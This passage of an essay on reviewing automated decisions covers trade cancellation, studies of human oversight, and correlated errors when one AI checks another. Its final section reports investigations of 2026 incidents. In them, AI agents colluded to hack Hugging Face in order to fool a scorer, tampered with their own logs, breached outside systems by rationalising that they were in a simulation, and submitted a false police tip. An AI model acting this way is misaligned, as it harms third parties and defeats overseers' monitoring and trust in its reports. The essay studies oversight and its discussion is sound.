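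Few other automated acts are as reversible as trades. Nobody can give a patient back missed weeks of therapy, or undo it when an AI agent copies files from an outside computer.

### What the other side loses

Cancelling a trade takes something from the person on the other side, who may have done nothing wrong. Suppose a stock was at $50 at 2:40, and during the flash crash a trader bought 1,000 shares at $20 and resold them minutes later at $45, for an apparent profit of $25,000. The exchange then cancels her purchase because it was 60% below the 2:40 price, but lets her sale stand because it was only 10% below.

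She now has to deliver 1,000 shares that she does not own. If the price has returned to $50, she must pay $50,000 for shares she sold for $45,000, so she loses $5,000. If the exchange had cancelled both trades or neither, she would not have lost anything. In an event this large, an officer who followed the agreed standard could not make an exception for her.

Fixed thresholds do give traders certainty. A trader who knows that the threshold is 30% can buy at 25% below the reference price and expect to keep the shares. With a case-by-case test of fairness, she would have to guess how an officer might later view her conduct. In a market where people resell within minutes, that certainty is probably worth some unfair results. Fixed thresholds would be much harder to justify for decisions such as Mr D's visa, where nobody else had relied on the mistake and a few more days' thought would have done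 little harm.

### From cancelling trades to preventing them

Regulators improved the cancellation rules and also tried to prevent mistaken trades. Within weeks of the flash crash, the exchanges and FINRA proposed pausing trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price had moved more than 10% in the preceding five minutes. They then designed price bands, which prevent trades outside a range around a recent average price.

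For a share trading at $20, the bands might be $18 and $22. If the price stays at one of these limits for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading, which gives people time to decide whether the share's value has really changed. In the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), Nasdaq argued that the bands could be considered "superior protection" because they prevent bad trades. Prevention also spares people like the trader who resold at $45, because nobody can rely on a trade that never took place. The exchanges largely ended reviews during the main session in 2022.

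The bands can also be wrong. In one of Nasdaq's examples, a company merges every ten of its shares into one, so a share that closed at $5 should be worth $50. It opens at $5 by mistake, and the system calculates bands of $4.50 and $5.50 around that price, so every trade within them is at about a tenth of the correct price. Exchanges kept the power to cancel trades afterwards in such cases, using the correct value as the reference price.

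Price bands might not have stopped Knight either. They limit how far a price can move in a short time, but not how many shares a faulty program can buy. Knight needed a check on its own orders before they reached the market, and the SEC penalised it for lacking one.

Cancellation is about to become more important again, because five exchanges are scheduled to start overnight trading, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., on 6 December 2026, according to Walia's *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary overnight price bands, generally 20% above and below the day's closing or late-evening prices. Trading will not pause automatically during these hours. The exchanges will also keep reviewing overnight trades under the thresholds they use for early-morning trading, as NYSE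 Arca, one of the five, confirms in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026).

These two sets of limits do not match. If a share closes at $60 and stays there all evening, the overnight bands will allow trades up to $72, but a purchase at $63.60 is 6% above that price and can be cancelled. Someone who sells at $64 could make a trade that the bands allow and have it cancelled half an hour later. The exchanges removed this conflict from the main session in 2022. They plan to study how overnight trading works before they propose permanent limits for it.

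## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

An exchange officer who cancels a trade mostly has to compare two prices, but other reviewers have to judge whether a refusal or a suspension was right. Overturn rates don't show how many mistakes these reviewers miss. To measure that, researchers need cases chosen at random for review, or cases where they already know the machine was wrong. A few studies have one or the other.

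### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

The closest thing to a trial of review itself did not involve AI. US veterans who are refused disability benefits can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where about 90 judges used to decide some 50,000 cases a year. The Board randomly picked 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for "quality review". Full-time staff attorneys read each of these drafts and, if they found a legal error, sent the judge a memo so the judge could correct it.

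The Board picked cases for review at random, so any later difference between reviewed and unreviewed cases should be due to the review. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, looked for such a difference in data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. If the review worked, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, and the court above the Board should have sent fewer of them back. The review had no appreciable effect on either rate, and the estimates were too precise for a small sample to explain that result.

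Their explanation is that the Board also used the reviews to calculate an "accuracy rate", which it reported to Congress as 91% to 95%. Every error an attorney flagged lowered that figure. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), the Board counted errors extremely leniently. Ho and his co-authors concluded from internal records that the programme's failure was "likely by design". A companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that the Board used the programme to placate Congress. David Ames, who worked on both papers, had run the quality review office, so he knew it first-hand, though he also had a reform of his own to recommend.

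An accuracy rate of 91% to 95% implies that the attorneys found fault with only 5% to 9% of the drafts. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, but a rate that high is still hard to reconcile with the attorneys having checked the drafts carefully.

Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, also point out that errors in veterans' claims were about as common in unappealed cases as in all cases. Veterans' claims differ from requests to health insurers, but the finding is a reason to doubt that people appeal most wrong decisions and leave correct ones unappealed.

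The attorneys reviewed drafts before anyone had acted on the decision, so this was not strictly after-the-fact review, and errors should have been easier to correct. The study also tested only one programme, and it cannot show how much better independent reviewers would have done.

The Board's results had not obviously improved by 2023. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from Congress's auditors, reports that the court had sent back about 80% of appealed decisions over three years, often because the judge had not adequately explained the findings. The Board had also lost data, so GAO could not verify its accuracy rate for two of the four years examined. Since December 2024, judges have had ten days to say whether they will correct an error that the attorneys flag, and the Board says most agree to. This is an improvement, but it doesn't address errors the attorneys don't flag.

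### What people do with a machine's answer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask, although many laws assume that a person can catch a machine's mistakes. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared them with research on how people use algorithms. In London, for example, police officers supervising a live facial recognition system judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant, which increases detention.

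Green worries that a nominal human check makes a bad algorithm look acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors onto junior staff. Before adopting an algorithm, he would require agencies to show that it is suitable and that any human oversight works, and to get the public's approval. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, accept that overseers may rely too much on AI and lack time or knowledge, but think human oversight still seems preferable as an extra safeguard.

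Green also criticises the right to human intervention after a decision. People have to request it once the harm has begun, many lack the means or knowledge to do so, and reviewers are bad at telling when the algorithm is wrong. The first two objections fit the low appeal rates in health insurance and aged care. The last has less support, because he relies mostly on studies of people who see a prediction and then decide. Someone reviewing an appeal may also have a doctor's letter or a bank statement that the algorithm never had.

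Green acknowledges one study in which people did catch many errors. In August 2016, workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using software that rated the risk to a child from 1 to 20. They used the score when deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. The county later discovered that a fault had given the software wrong inputs, making some scores too high or too low.

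In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that workers saw on 11,802 reports with the scores the software should have shown. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. They seem to have been right to do so, because the county went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

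Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The software marked the most serious cases as mandatory investigations, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases marked this way, and 57% of those the software had marked by mistake. Some of these families may have needed a visit anyway, but the mistaken labels probably led to some unnecessary visits.

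De-Arteaga and her colleagues think it helped that workers heard the call and could open the county's records themselves. The fault had corrupted the software's input but not the records. The workers had also learned the job before the software arrived, so newcomers might do worse. These explanations are plausible, but the study could not test them. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and even a correct score is only a prediction. Australian aged care assessors also have first-hand information, but they cannot override their software.

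The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people would resist discriminatory advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues enlisted 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some worked alone, and some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told this group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

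The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women, while those who used the generic model favoured men. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded in a summary that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

However, the professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking its advice. The discriminatory model therefore changed the overall pattern of choices even though they often disagreed with it. An appeal might have gone differently, because these professionals never heard from the applicants they rejected. They were also paid for how well their chosen applicants performed, not for fairness.

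Participants in a University of Washington hiring experiment also tended to mirror biased recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was.

### Doctors working with language models

Many of the trials with language models come from medicine, and *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. Both trials used a model that is now long out of date.

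In another experiment in the summary, clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate when they received systematically biased AI recommendations. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect. The title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) indicates that good and bad effects can occur together.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether someone catches errors. Suppose an AI gets 900 out of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right. A reviewer who always agrees with it also gets 900 right, but catches none of its 100 errors. A reviewer who ignores the AI and is right 80% of the time gets only 800 right, but catches 80 of the errors. The first reviewer would score higher in a trial that measured average accuracy.

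In an appeals office, the sceptic might be far more useful. If 60% of the appealed decisions are wrong, the deferential reviewer is right 40% of the time and the sceptic 80%. Trials in which the AI is usually right may therefore be weak evidence of how the same people would handle appeals.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a more useful measure. Researchers record a person's own judgement, show the person the machine's answer and count how often the person gives up a correct judgement for the machine's wrong one. This separates automation bias from ordinary mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A figure from a hospital or a hiring experiment is therefore unlikely to hold for every appeals office.

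### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which making people decide before they saw a machine's answer reduced their over-reliance on it.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, tested whether it matters when clinicians see an AI's opinion, using a version of GPT customised for working with clinicians. One group got the AI's opinion at the start, and another got it as a second opinion. Both did better than clinicians using conventional resources, by 9.9 percentage points with the AI first and 6.8 with the AI second. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). *AI Consilium* adds that clinicians working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

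The trial provides no evidence that deciding first improves average accuracy. It could still help people catch the AI's mistakes, even if it also makes them ignore some of its good advice. The averages do not show whether this happened.

Blind review is also harder to arrange for appeals than for diagnoses. A reviewer can guess that the machine refused the application, because people rarely appeal a decision in their favour. To prevent this, an office could mix appealed files with a random sample of others and remove the machine's result from all of them. Reviewers would decide each case on the original file, and only then read the appellant's letter and any new evidence. This would take more staff time, but the random sample would also show how many uncontested decisions were wrong.

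### When another AI does the checking

An AI reviewer could examine every decision within seconds, including those that nobody contests. On social media this could relieve overloaded staff, although EU law forbids platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone.

It might also be more consistent. Ho, Marcus and Ray cite two American judges who heard disability appeals in the same office from the same population of claimants. One granted 89% of the claims and the other 19%.

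An AI reviewer is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. In answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

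Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but choosing a model from another company did not guarantee different ones. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models also had more similar errors. Today's models are better than the ones in this study and should make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder for another model to catch.

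A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose one model decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and another model checks them all. Each is wrong in a share *p* of cases, here 10%. Let *c* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Then:

share of errors that the checker repeats = p + c × (1 − p)

| Correlation between errors (c) | Errors the checker repeats | Errors it catches |
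|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18 |

The checker would score 90% when tested alone, regardless of the correlation, so an agency could not tell from that score whether the checker would catch 90 errors or 18.

The 60% that Kim and his colleagues measured covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not this correlation. But they also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and compared the results with human ratings. For typical models from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. If that figure applied to yes-or-no decisions, the checker would catch fewer than a third of the errors. The 0.65 figure may be too high, though, because the researchers treated the human ratings as correct. Whenever a human rater made a mistake, two models that gave the right rating would appear to share an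 error.

A less accurate human can catch more errors than an AI whose mistakes overlap with the first model's. If the AI checker's mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 with the model's, it catches 45 of the model's 100 errors. A person who is wrong 30% of the time, but independently of the model, would catch 70. That person would also disagree with 270 of the 900 correct decisions, compared with 45 for the AI checker. It would be a bad idea to let either reverse decisions automatically. Disagreement works better as a reason for someone to examine the case more carefully, though the human checker would send 340 cases for examination and the AI checker 90.

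Adding more models may not help much if they all fail on the same cases. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed on the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. Some of the official answers may have been wrong, but that is unlikely to explain all 160 failures.

Shared errors can also make a system look more accurate than it is. When Kim and his co-authors used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader inflated the scores of less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company as the grader. The grader also underrated models more accurate than itself. An agency that audited its software this way could report a flattering accuracy rate, as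 the Board of Veterans' Appeals did, without anyone intending to mislead.

The same problem can follow a person from one organisation to another. Kim and his colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If each employer had picked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20) would have got none. Good recruiters would presumably have rejected some of the 20% too. But applying elsewhere does little to help an applicant whom the models misjudge.

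### Which working conditions help

The evidence is strongest for access to information. The Allegheny County workers could look at the original records, and they often noticed when the score was too low. An explanation of the machine's result is not an adequate substitute, as the clinicians with biased AI showed. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working out the problem alone. A bank statement showing that a payment belonged to someone else would make checking that easy, but a list of factors and weights probably would not.

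The main evidence for making reviewers independent comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where reviewers worked for an organisation that looked worse whenever they found an error. When decisions they had passed were appealed, an outside court found fault with most of them. This is strong evidence against that arrangement, but nobody randomly assigned cases to independent reviewers for comparison. Ho, Marcus and Ray also warn that outsiders may know less about the work, and that decision-makers may ignore feedback from reviewers they don't respect.

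According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias, and the answer may depend on the task. A reviewer with two minutes cannot read a long medical file. But the Board's attorneys reviewed drafts full-time and still made no measurable difference, so extra time does not help much when reviewers have a reason not to find errors.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they lacked feedback, because they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been correct. Sending cases back does not seem to be enough alone. Ho, Marcus and Ray report that by the early 2000s, the Social Security Administration had found that returning disability cases to its judges had not changed their behaviour much, and that the reasons for returning cases had stayed much the same over time.

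The agency made more progress when it looked for patterns across cases. Through quality reviews, it traced some persistent errors to unclear policies, which it then clarified. Ho, Marcus and Ray say this helped judges decide later cases more accurately and consistently. Ray used to help run the agency's appeals operation, so this is partly an insider's account, and it doesn't include a controlled comparison.

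## Investigations of AI agents that acted outside their limits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task on its own, running commands and reading the results. Hugging Face had no decision to appeal, and nobody could undo the break-in the way an exchange cancels a mistaken trade. But an investigation could help prevent another break-in if it found out why the agents did it and OpenAI acted on the findings.

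### What the agents did and why

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proved it had succeeded. This was unintentionally impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs, and agents given impossible tasks often looked for a way to cheat.

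OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These 700 agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

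The agents already knew how to produce the flags, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the transcript of each agent's work and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's computers to get around this check, and METR concluded that their main aim was to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI had originally reported that the agents' goal was to steal the test's solutions. The goal matters for prevention, because better protection for the answers would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool a scorer. Removing the impossible tasks, or not failing agents for reporting that a task is impossible, seems more likely to help.

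Agents also interfered with the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But the investigators relied on the same transcripts that agents had interfered with, and METR could not rule out having missed subtler tampering.

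Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking anyone, although the agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May. For its own investigation, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards treated this like a request to launch one, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Hugging Face then used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead.

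### What METR could see

OpenAI asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate. On 29 July they agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI let it use about $400,000 worth of AI analysis for free.

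The original plan was for two days of visits. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, from agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had joined the attack. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, METR could easily have published a misleading account.

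OpenAI deserves credit for extending the investigation, but the terms still excluded much of what matters for control. METR did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, whether the planned fixes were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether similar incidents had happened before. The agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, outside the agreed dates. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thinks this later episode is probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem.

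METR also could not run the main model involved, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, an internal prototype, and closed it to researchers. That is a sensible way to stop a dangerous system, but it prevented METR from testing whether the agents would have behaved differently if the task had been possible or the instruction clearer. OpenAI could have let the investigators run the model on an isolated computer.

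OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, apart from the cuts it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. One of those cuts removed information about how the main model was trained and used, which could be essential for explaining the behaviour. METR also says it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The investigators seem to have been competent and candid, but they depended on OpenAI's goodwill to do the work.

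OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR. It covers the whole two months in less depth and includes a plan to improve security and incident response. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. METR did not see this report before publication and has not verified it.

### Using AI to read the evidence

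Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts in six days, as many were millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents also ran on this OpenAI model.

This caused the kind of problem one would expect from the experiments on correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look innocent. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that the proposal was malicious. When METR had another copy of the model review the summary, that copy suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since other agents had approved the change.

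METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed a lie. A model from another company might have been less biased in the agents' favor, but giving people more time to check the AI's work would have been a safer improvement.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

On 23 July Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents and stopped its cybersecurity tests. A week later it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during such tests. Anthropic says it reviewed 141,006 test runs to find these incidents. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations had noticed the break-ins before Anthropic contacted them.

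Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, from January. The company found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside group it had asked to investigate. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the transcripts, changed the evidence they saw and observed whether they acted differently. METR could not run this kind of experiment on OpenAI's main model.

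The most worrying results concerned Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. Another model had stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, but when the researchers restarted it, it continued in most of the new runs.

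These experiments are good evidence against the original explanation, and Anthropic had little to gain from blaming its own product instead of a configuration error. But Anthropic still chose the methods and judged the results. Its agreement with METR gives the investigators eight weeks, which Anthropic and METR can agree to extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may also share confidential information with the investigators. These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI, but they too depend on the company's consent.

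After the incidents, Anthropic paused some training and moved teams to security work until they met set criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen and alert staff. The company found that these monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

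It is harder to tell whether the models have improved because of the review. In a reconstruction of one situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic suspects changes in training explain the improvement, but it could not find a single root cause for the original behaviour. The newer models also correctly said that the reconstruction was a simulation, so the 30% rate may not predict how often they would do this to a real company.

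### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a message to a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, among other things, but had not told it to avoid forms.

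Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about it. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

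The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). In others, models ran commands on an outside server, got around restrictions on data or submitted a real government form by mistake. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the names of most of the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means the public has only Anthropic's judgement of how serious those cases were.

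The Philadelphia case is different because the police published their own statement. They agreed that the harm was limited but credited their own safeguards for that. They also stressed that it was serious for an AI to pose as someone who knew about a murder. Both views are fair, since a spam filter may have been all that kept detectives from spending time on an invented witness.

Anthropic ended the testing process that had produced the tip and added a check for future tests. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The suspension does not require Anthropic to predict the next mistake, so it should prevent more kinds of incident than a new instruction not to submit forms. It does not cover customers' agents, which still need the internet to do their work.

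### Reporting deadlines and audits

The victim noticed the attack on Hugging Face within days, while Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months.

| Incident | Date | Who noticed first | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | 2 days |
| Claude's first three known break-ins | earliest in April | Anthropic | up to 3 months |
| Claude's fourth known break-in | January | Anthropic | 7 months |
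| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic | 72 days |

The table suggests a weakness in laws that require companies to report incidents. It does not show that Hugging Face was more careful than Anthropic, because hundreds of agents attacking one company are easier to notice than a single message in a web form.

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic noticed the false tip after 72 days and called the police nine days later, which would have met a 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one. Even if Anthropic had called within an hour of discovering the tip, the police would have heard from the company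 more than two months after the tip was made.

The false tip almost certainly did not count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. As enacted in 2025, the law covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that even the Hugging Face attack did not qualify, since nobody was hurt and the agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer. Congressman Suhas Subramanyam, who wants a federal duty to report, said after the attack that reporting such incidents was still voluntary. His statement overlooks SB 53, but may be close to the truth for incidents like these.

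The reports that California does receive are exempt from public records requests. There are good reasons to keep a weakness secret until it is fixed, but other developers cannot learn from reports they never see. Similarly, the tribunal rulings on Robodebt were of little use to other debtors because they were unpublished.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Trump administration said on 9 October it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. This requirement would help organisations like the three that had not noticed Claude's break-ins, but only if the AI company has noticed the incident.

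Audits could shorten the delay before discovery. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that Illinois will be the first state to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. An auditor could ask how a company searches its transcripts and test whether the search finds incidents the auditor has planted. An auditor who only checked that the company had a written policy would probably not have found the January break-in.

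A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence about an incident. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If the case gets far enough, the state could demand records on the questions that METR's agreement excluded. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has also sued. OpenAI told ABC News that this second suit was "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Any penalty may come years after the attack, which would weaken deterrence, as with Uber's fine.

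### What an accident investigator can demand

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the fatal crash of Uber's self-driving test car, can investigate without being invited. It can subpoena records and witnesses, take custody of wreckage and decide which questions to pursue. Airlines and manufacturers provide experts for its investigations, but the board writes its own conclusions.

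With similar powers, an AI investigator could have followed the agents into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, demanded access to a working copy of the main model, and examined how OpenAI had trained it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, points out that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Her comparison answers OpenAI's concern about trade secrets fairly well, because an investigator can see confidential material without publishing it.

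Investigators with compulsory powers would also not have to worry, as METR did, about future invitations. Companies might become less forthcoming, a problem that US aviation law partly solves by keeping the safety board's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, though victims can still use the underlying facts. OpenAI, which now faces two lawsuits over the attack, had no such protection when it opened its records to METR. A company without that protection has a reason to keep investigators' questions narrow.

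The board's recommendations are not binding, but the federal transport department must reply in writing within 90 days to any it receives. If AI developers had a similar duty, their replies would at least show which findings they had rejected.

This model of investigation would be expensive to copy. Investigators would need enough computing power to analyse millions of pages of transcripts, and probably an AI system not built by the company under investigation. They could not examine every minor incident. METR suggests that companies log incidents systematically and that the most serious ones be investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers.

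### Review before release or during operation

Waiting for an incident means someone outside the company may get hurt first. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to step in earlier, but none was law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

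Requiring approval before release would probably not have prevented these incidents, though it makes sense for a product that millions of people will use. OpenAI never intended to release the main model that attacked Hugging Face. Claude's four break-ins happened during tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release. Requiring more such tests for approval could even lead to more break-ins unless someone checked the testing environment first.

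Evaluators inside the company would be better placed because they could check that environment and watch tests in progress. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. But isolation is not always possible. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test where the institute deliberately gave it internet access. In such tests, someone has to be able to stop the model while it is acting. The SAFE AI draft's liability rule would also offer compensation to the organisations that the agents broke into, which none of these investigations did. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

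Incident reviews remain necessary because people can only test for problems they have thought of. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never given a model a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether the targets were real and no permitted way to succeed, but it has now added one to its tests.

Minor incidents could provide such lessons with less harm to outsiders. Aviation authorities collect confidential reports of near misses for this reason, and an AI developer could learn a lot from a false tip that ended up in a spam folder. But SB 53 does not require developers to report such cases, so other companies learn of them only if the developer or the people affected choose to disclose them.

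## Which features of court and regulatory review carry over

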